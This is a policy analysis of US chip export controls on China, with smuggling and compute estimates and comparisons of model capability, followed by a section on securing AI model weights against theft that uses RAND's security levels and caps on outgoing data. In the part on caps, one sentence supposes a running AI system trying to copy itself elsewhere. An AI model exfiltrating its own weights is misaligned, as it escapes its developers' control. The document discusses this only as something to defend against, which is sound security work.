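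The AI Overwatch Act would block exports of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200, the best chip that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The bill also has provisions against Chinese companies renting remote access to advanced chips abroad.

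The version introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block a licence with a joint resolution. But the president, who oversees the Commerce Department, can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority to stop a sale he wanted. Even so, the notice would make it much harder to issue a controversial licence quietly.

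The Chip Security Act covers chips after their sale. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor inventories of them, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user.

The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, the start of the supply chain. American officials would first negotiate with allies over equipment sales to China, and the administration would then apply US controls to foreign companies' sales. An earlier version would have stopped ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China, but lawmakers softened it to require American permission instead. Control over servicing may matter a good deal, because complex machines need regular maintenance.

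By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the final defence package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, Eastland reported. Both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century, so these measures are more likely than most to become law. But they could still be dropped before the final text is out. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

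### Privacy, power and circumvention

Sastry and colleagues support compute governance, but they also list its risks, several of which are visible in the new rule and the bills.

One risk is to privacy and commercial secrets, because someone has to learn what a customer runs to find out whether it is training a forbidden model. Even the lighter checks in BIS's rule require a data centre to tell its supplier who its customers are and who owns them, and the supplier may also sell to the data centre's competitors. Tracking a chip's location is less intrusive because it doesn't reveal the customer's data. The paper recommends research into ways of checking what chips do without exposing the content of the work.

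Control over chips also gives power to whoever exercises it. A government that decides who gets chips largely decides who can develop advanced AI, and it could use that authority to favour its own companies or punish a country over an unrelated dispute. American companies already have an advantage under the November rule, because they can receive chips in Malaysia or Brazil without the licence that a local company needs. Remote shutdown would concentrate power further, which is a strong reason to require several parties' approval for it.

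The paper recommends safeguards that include reviewing the controls regularly, legally protecting the people they affect and leaving small-scale computing alone. Exempting small users protects researchers and ordinary businesses, and it does little to weaken controls meant to prevent huge training runs. The exemption is harder to reconcile with limiting agents, because a copy of the example model runs on five servers. To control how many copies exist, a government would have to supervise clusters that the paper would probably exempt. Closer limits on running models would also require the government to know more about people who are doing nothing dangerous.

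Technical progress also weakens any fixed threshold. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, the training run that would have taken 10.6 years on 757 H100s would take about 16 months on the same chips. BIS could lower the threshold, but that would affect more ordinary customers. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues single out narrow models, which do one kind of task. A limit designed for general-purpose systems would miss a biological model small enough to train on a modest cluster.

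Finally, controls give their targets a reason to get around them by smuggling chips, using other companies as fronts or developing their own supply chain. A new supply chain would take the longest but could do the policy the most lasting damage. If China learns to make competitive chips in large numbers, and other countries buy them to avoid American conditions, a few companies in friendly countries will no longer control the supply.

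## How well have chip controls worked?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and American export controls are one of the main reasons. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six to eight months, so it is hard to tell how much the controls have held Chinese AI back.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is hidden, so researchers have to estimate its scale from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute and 6% of the inference compute that China acquired that year.

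Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, later produced a larger estimate. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

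Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total at both points. For the first, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that such allegations are typically 80% accurate and that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Those two assumptions alone would give:

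282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Epoch's median from this method is lower, at 530,000, partly because it also allowed for missing chips that never reached China. The detection rate affects the result most, since the same calculation gives 282,000 with 80% detection and about 2.3 million with 10%. Epoch based its rate partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch.

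For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Chinese law allows people to sell these chips, so sellers advertise, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000. The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because some of the same cases appear in both and Epoch took its range for sales per seller from CNAS.

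| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Customs records offer a separate check on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is about what large-scale smuggling through Malaysia would produce, although trade figures between countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

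The biggest case is the 2026 prosecution of several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is half the total in its list of allegations. BIS had blocked shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so investigators may know of other cases that outsiders haven't counted.

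In another large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may not have gone to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Inspections don't always stop a sale. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list, which leaves out attempts known to have failed.

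A tighter rule can also push buyers toward smugglers. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier controls. China bought H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China over about the next three months. Epoch estimates that these had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, roughly what legal H20 sales had supplied in an average quarter. Some of this smuggling would have happened anyway, but the new restriction probably reduced China's supply by less than the lost H20 sales.

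### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad made much smuggling unnecessary. The National Law Review observes that companies had little reason to break the law by moving chips into China when they could apparently sell the chips' computing power there legally. Megaspeed also rented out computing power this way, serving Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, the Associated Press reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

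Renting probably gave China more compute than smuggling did. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch's figures imply that legal imports and Chinese factories had supplied about 1.2 million by the end of 2025. If smugglers brought in another 450,000, as ChinaTalk estimates, that leaves a little over 1 million, most of which would be rented. This estimate is rough because the two groups use different methods.

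The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists cloud computing among the ways Chinese companies bypass the controls. The November rule on remote access was meant to close this route, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

### Chinese-made chips

China's own factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei plans large improvements, but Nvidia is growing faster, and without access to foreign memory chips Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

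The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower forecast, which David Feith cites in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's website. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million forecast for the United States. Feith adds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's latest, the Ascend 950PR, is still behind Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

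Even these figures may overstate what China can make alone. Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into manufacturing about 2 million chiplets (small pieces of silicon that go into a larger chip), according to congressional testimony reported by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. China also depends on foreign equipment. The House committee found that China remains the world's largest market for chipmaking machines despite the restrictions.

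Chinese-made chips are harder to use for a big training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an older analysis, cites problems including a high defect rate and a supply split among many developers.

### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule required independent testing of the chips in the United States, and a 25% tariff applied when they passed through the country (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

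By May the Commerce Department had approved licences for Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell 272,000 older-generation chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent's share was 150,000, although the Pentagon had put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Both figures come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

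But hardly any chips had arrived by July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing didn't want its companies to depend on American technology. That month officials reportedly told some of them they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 across all companies, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but the terms kept most of each company's allowance outside mainland China.

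By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to two unnamed people quoted by Reuters in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so this stockpile would have nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch estimates were smuggled through 2025. But Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile that large. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. It may have sold others earlier, but 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion at that price.

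Nvidia then stopped shipping these products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts this on 17 November and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies still badly want the chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices are good evidence of a shortage, because competition among smugglers would push prices down if they could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted. But the Chinese government caused part of the shortage in late 2026 by holding back chips that the US had licensed.

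CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful and comply with the export rules. Orders of that size suggest that China's biggest technology companies have money for hardware but can't get what they would prefer.

### The gap in computing power

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which covers up to the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. This figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's total, which includes them, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the 20 million it takes as the world total.

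The largest training runs differ even more in size. Epoch's largest estimate for a Chinese model is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. Chinese developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate.

China has enough chips in total for much larger runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 1% of the 2.8 million total. But many companies share those chips and also need them to serve customers and run experiments, and the rented chips are spread across several countries. A shortage can therefore keep any one company from assembling a large cluster long before the country as a whole runs out.

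### Measuring the gap in capability

The most careful public comparisons of American and Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model completes the task is:

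p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The main advantage over a simple average is that CAISI can compare models that took different tests, because the method accounts for each task's difficulty. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

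CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag by finding when American models reached the same level. GPT-5, released about eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well.

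DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. They differ from CAISI's estimate largely because of the choice of tests. On a 2024 mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, so the test couldn't separate them. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because developers can't train a model on a private test and CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. However, CAISI is an American government agency judging a Chinese competitor, and outsiders can't check results on the tests it keeps private.

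The next evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In hacking, it matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is only four months older. The drop in the gap from eight months to six isn't firm evidence that China is catching up, because GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, a difference within the margin of error.

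In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat the best American models in tests of coding the front end (the part of a website that users see), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also thought the release disproved the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs too "compute poor" to reach the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

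Kimi K3 did worse on tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, so Kimi K3 may be closer to the frontier in other work.

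### What else could explain the lag

A lag in months shows how far one country's models are behind another's, but not why they are behind. Knowing what the controls caused would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them.

Money could explain some of the difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls, especially among start-ups. A start-up that couldn't afford 30,000 advanced chips would be short of compute even if Nvidia could sell to it freely. Capital is less of a constraint for Alibaba, which plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

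The lag would probably look larger if the controls were the only influence on it. Chinese developers can learn from published American research, and may train their models on American models' answers, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes in discussing the accusations against Moonshot. A follower can also skip approaches that the leader has found not to work. Without the controls, a Chinese company with both the chips and these advantages might have caught up.

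The controls also kept changing. DeepSeek did some of its best-known work on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 update. Washington later restricted the H20 and then allowed it again, and in 2026 it licensed the stronger H200. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls this record "inconsistent and mercurial". Any measured effect therefore combines the effects of several policies, some of which lasted only a few months. Chips also work for years, so a company that bought plenty before a ban feels the ban's full effect only later.

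### Falling compute requirements

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, or between 1.8 and 5.3 across the interval. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the yearly factor had reached about four.

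Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. This is what an equally capable model would take three years later at each of the rates that Ho and colleagues considered:

| Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ |

Even at the slowest rate, the run would be smaller than the largest run Epoch has estimated for a Chinese model. Chip controls can therefore delay a fixed ability, such as useful help with making a pathogen, but they can't prevent it indefinitely unless the government keeps tightening them.

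Two analysts quoted in The Cipher Brief argue that Americans can use better algorithms too. If one company has 25 times as many chips as another and both double their efficiency, the first still has 25 times as much effective compute, and it can train a better model than before. James Sanders of CNAS says that reaching a given ability takes less compute each year, while extending the frontier takes more. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, says that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier".

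Some improvements may even favour companies with more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, chiefly the move to the transformer. Improvements that work equally well at small scale could account for only a small part of it. If this continues, companies with small clusters will gain less from new methods than the average rates suggest.

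These rates also make the measured lag rather puzzling. If a company has a fraction f of the leader's training compute, and the requirement halves every h months, then better algorithms alone would let it match the leader after:

h × log₂(1 ÷ f) months

A 25-fold gap in compute is 4.64 halvings, so with a halving time of eight months the lag should be about 37 months. With a halving time of five months, it should be about 23. CAISI measured lags of eight months for one model and six for another. Either the published estimates miss some large Chinese training runs, or Chinese developers are making up the difference through, for example, better post-training, learning from American models or using their compute more carefully. A large estimated gap in training compute therefore does not reliably mean an equally large gap in ability, and chip counts alone are a poor measure of how well the controls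 work.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics think the controls have encouraged China to do without American technology. They include Graylin and Rosenwasser, The Cipher Brief, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025.

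Chatham House, the British research institute, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but thinks the companies adapt, as DeepSeek did with better memory management and synthetic data (training examples that a model generates). It expects any single point of control to fail in time, and would combine limits on large training runs with checks on who can use advanced models and how much.

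Rasser thinks Ren's timetable isn't credible for the most advanced chips, and that the controls don't have to stop all evasion if they make it costly and keep it small. Sanders goes further and says that with enough political will, the United States could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, partly by verifying where chips are. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, also thinks the controls constrain China and that the government could enforce them better.

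If the defenders are right about capability, Chinese models would be clearly closer to the frontier without the controls than the six to eight months CAISI found. They might match American models, or lead in some areas. Chinese companies would also own much more than 5% of the leading AI compute. The claim about compute seems very likely, given the prices these companies pay for smuggled servers and the size of their legal orders. The claim about models is plausible but harder to support, because Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier with so little compute.

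If the critics are right, China's lag without controls would be about the same or even longer, because Chinese developers would have had less reason to use computing power efficiently. China would also be making far fewer chips of its own. But China's big push into semiconductors began in 2014, eight years before the main chip controls, and is set to receive well over $150 billion by 2030. Much of that investment would have happened anyway. Huawei's small output also shows that the push hasn't yet replaced much American supply.

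Both sides could be partly right, because they are often talking about different periods. The controls may limit what Chinese companies can train and run in 2026 and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s is perhaps the best evidence for the longer-term worry, since a government that expected to buy American chips indefinitely would have had little reason to hold them up in Hong Kong.

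## Can weights be kept from being stolen?

Chip controls mainly slow training, which a company can skip by stealing a finished model's weights. A developer could nearly rule out theft by keeping the weights on a disconnected computer in a vault, but then it couldn't sell access to the model. A service that runs 1,000 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter example model holds the weights in the memory of about 38,000 chips, often in another company's building, and those machines have to answer customers over the internet.

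Weights can be protected because hardly anyone who uses them needs to see them. Customers send text and get text back, and most researchers only need to run or adjust the model. The developer can therefore set up machines that take in questions and return answers but offer no ordinary way to copy out the file. The file's size also helps, because an engineer can memorize a network's design but not 2 terabytes of numbers.

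### RAND's attackers and security levels

The standard reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. It lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the system that decides who gets access
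- going around the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacking the AI software, or reconstructing a model from its answers
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that should be disconnected
- getting into buildings and machines physically
- tampering with things the developer buys
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

A developer has to defend against all nine, because an attacker may need only one. A developer with flawless software could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, or to someone who tampered with a server before it was delivered.

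The experts also estimated each kind of attacker's chance of success with each method against an average technology company. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of exploiting an existing flaw in the company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for leading state hacking groups, so a company that prepares for criminals may not have considered them.

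RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defines a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights encrypted and kept only on servers; outside security tests |
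| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, behind software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data, built into hardware; encryption during use; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

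Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the weights. Level 4 is meant to stop operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and level 5 is meant to stop the handful it cares about most. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. It also concluded that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

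The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought the measures in level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. They are also hard to test, because a company that has never noticed a state attack can't tell whether its defences worked or it failed to detect an attack.

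### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't independently confirm the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

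In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level (described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company that can't stop sophisticated ones probably falls a little short of it.

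Both companies replied to the *Financial Times* report, and neither disputed the rating in its reply as reported. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry have to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the news site Protothema.

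Anthropic's own scale is easy to confuse with RAND's. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a standard that covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A company can meet that standard without reaching RAND's level 3.

Progress since 2024 has been slower than it could have been. RAND (2024) named several priorities, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and running programmes to catch insider threats. It found that none was in wide use at the time, though companies could have adopted all of them within a year.

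The main obstacle is that security slows research. Rosen said that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the computers its developers use. Six weeks is about a fifth of the six to eight months by which the best American models lead the best Chinese ones. Giving up that much of the lead is a large loss if the weights were safe anyway, but a small one if it prevents a theft that would have erased the whole lead.

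A company that accepts this burden alone also falls behind its American competitors, which is a reason for the government to set a common requirement. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories could do much more and should be required to. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the laboratories.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard, and that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical data-centre parts. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an early attempt to specify what a level 5 data centre would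 need while still letting researchers work productively, so that companies can plan for it before they build.

### Fewer people and encrypted memory

When fewer people have access to the weights, an insider is less likely to steal them and an outsider has fewer accounts to take over. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

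It also isn't obvious whom to count. A developer may authorise very few people to read the weights, while far more, including technicians at a cloud company, can access the machines that process them. Weights also tend to be stored where it's convenient, but keeping them on a laptop fails even level 2. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although companies were moving away from this.

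RAND's main proposal for getting around the dispute is to let more people work with the model without being able to copy it. Researchers would use a small program that can run or adjust the model but can't export the weights file. Anyone who does need a full copy, perhaps to open a new data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Encryption protects weights stored on a drive or sent over a network, but chips can't practically calculate with encrypted numbers, so the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's other software, and even its administrator, can't read. The processor typically gets the key only after proving that it is running approved software. An intruder who copies the drive or the ordinary memory gets the weights only in encrypted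 form.

This was one of two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed, though they didn't consider the technology ready for commercial use in mid-2024. It is particularly useful to a developer that rents its machines, because the developer doesn't have to trust the owner's staff as much. The developer still has to trust the chip's designer, and the approved software can have flaws.

### Limits on outgoing data

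A limit on outgoing data can still work after an attacker has got past the passwords and the people. Suppose a developer lets no more than 1 megabit per second leave the machines that hold its 2-terabyte file, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits long:

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days

Without the cap, the file could cross a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. The cap would also slow a running system that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

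The delay gives the developer half a year to notice the theft and makes the stolen model less valuable. A rival that needs six months to copy a model gets one that is six months old, roughly as far behind as the best Chinese models already are. But the delay only helps if the developer uses it to look for intruders. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

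The figure of 185 days depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change | Time for the file to leave |
|---|---|
| None | 185 days |
| Each parameter takes 4 bits and not 8 | 93 days |
| A tenth of the data is enough to be useful | 19 days |
| Ten exits each have their own 1-megabit cap | 19 days |
| The model has ten times as many parameters | About 5 years |
| The cap is ten times lower | About 5 years |

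RAND therefore advises developers to leave a wide margin by assuming that the useful part of a file is at least ten times smaller than the file itself. It also gives an example of a much stricter cap, which would let less than 1% of the weights' size leave in a year. For the example model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, or about 5 kilobits per second.

Customers' answers have to leave as well. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so the 750 agents in the earlier example, which produce 37,500 tokens per second on 20 copies of the model, send out:

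37,500 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 1.2 million bits per second

They already slightly exceed the cap. A service with 1,000 copies would send out about 60 megabits per second, enough to send the whole file in three days. A popular service therefore can't use a single cap for all traffic. It can limit the customers' channel to text the model has just generated, watch that channel closely, and apply the strict cap to everything else.

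RAND suggests allowing researchers perhaps 1 gigabyte each per month, with a firm limit of about 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need 2,000 months, or about 167 years, to take the example file. The number of people with access still matters under this cap, because fifty compromised accounts would need only 40 months, or 4 if a tenth of the file were enough.

The cap hardly affects researchers who test a model by asking it questions. It is a bigger obstacle for interpretability researchers, who study how a model reaches its answers by recording the numbers that pass between its layers. If a model has 100 layers and each one puts out 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, the record of a single token is 3.2 megabytes and takes about 26 seconds to send out at 1 megabit per second. The record for a page of text would take several hours. Researchers can avoid most of this delay by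 doing the analysis inside the protected system and taking out only the results, but they would have to rebuild their tools. RAND found that popular debugging and interpretability software relies on full access to the weights.

Another option is an isolated room where engineers can do whatever they like with the weights, because the machines have no outside connection and guards keep storage devices from going in or out. This gives researchers the most freedom, but it costs more and is hard to extend to hundreds of people.

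RAND's experts argued heatedly over these caps. Some found them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate research. Each view is plausible for some laboratories. A company that mostly sells answers from a finished model can tightly cap the rest of its traffic. One that changes its models every day and moves them between data centres needs many exceptions, and a thief may be able to exploit one.

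### Known thefts

Reuters reported at the start of October 2026 that few thefts of weights were publicly known (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Laboratories complain far more often that Chinese companies train models on answers from the laboratories' models, which doesn't require a break-in.

In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second. The second was in January 2024, when an employee of a Mistral AI customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared early with the customer. In both cases the weights got out through people who had legitimate access, and the public found out because somebody posted the file.

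Other known thefts mostly involved information about how companies build AI. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology, but not its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the *New York Times* reported the theft more than a year later. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres over about a year. A jury later convicted him. Gladstone AI says it also heard of an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but it did not name the company or specify what was stolen.

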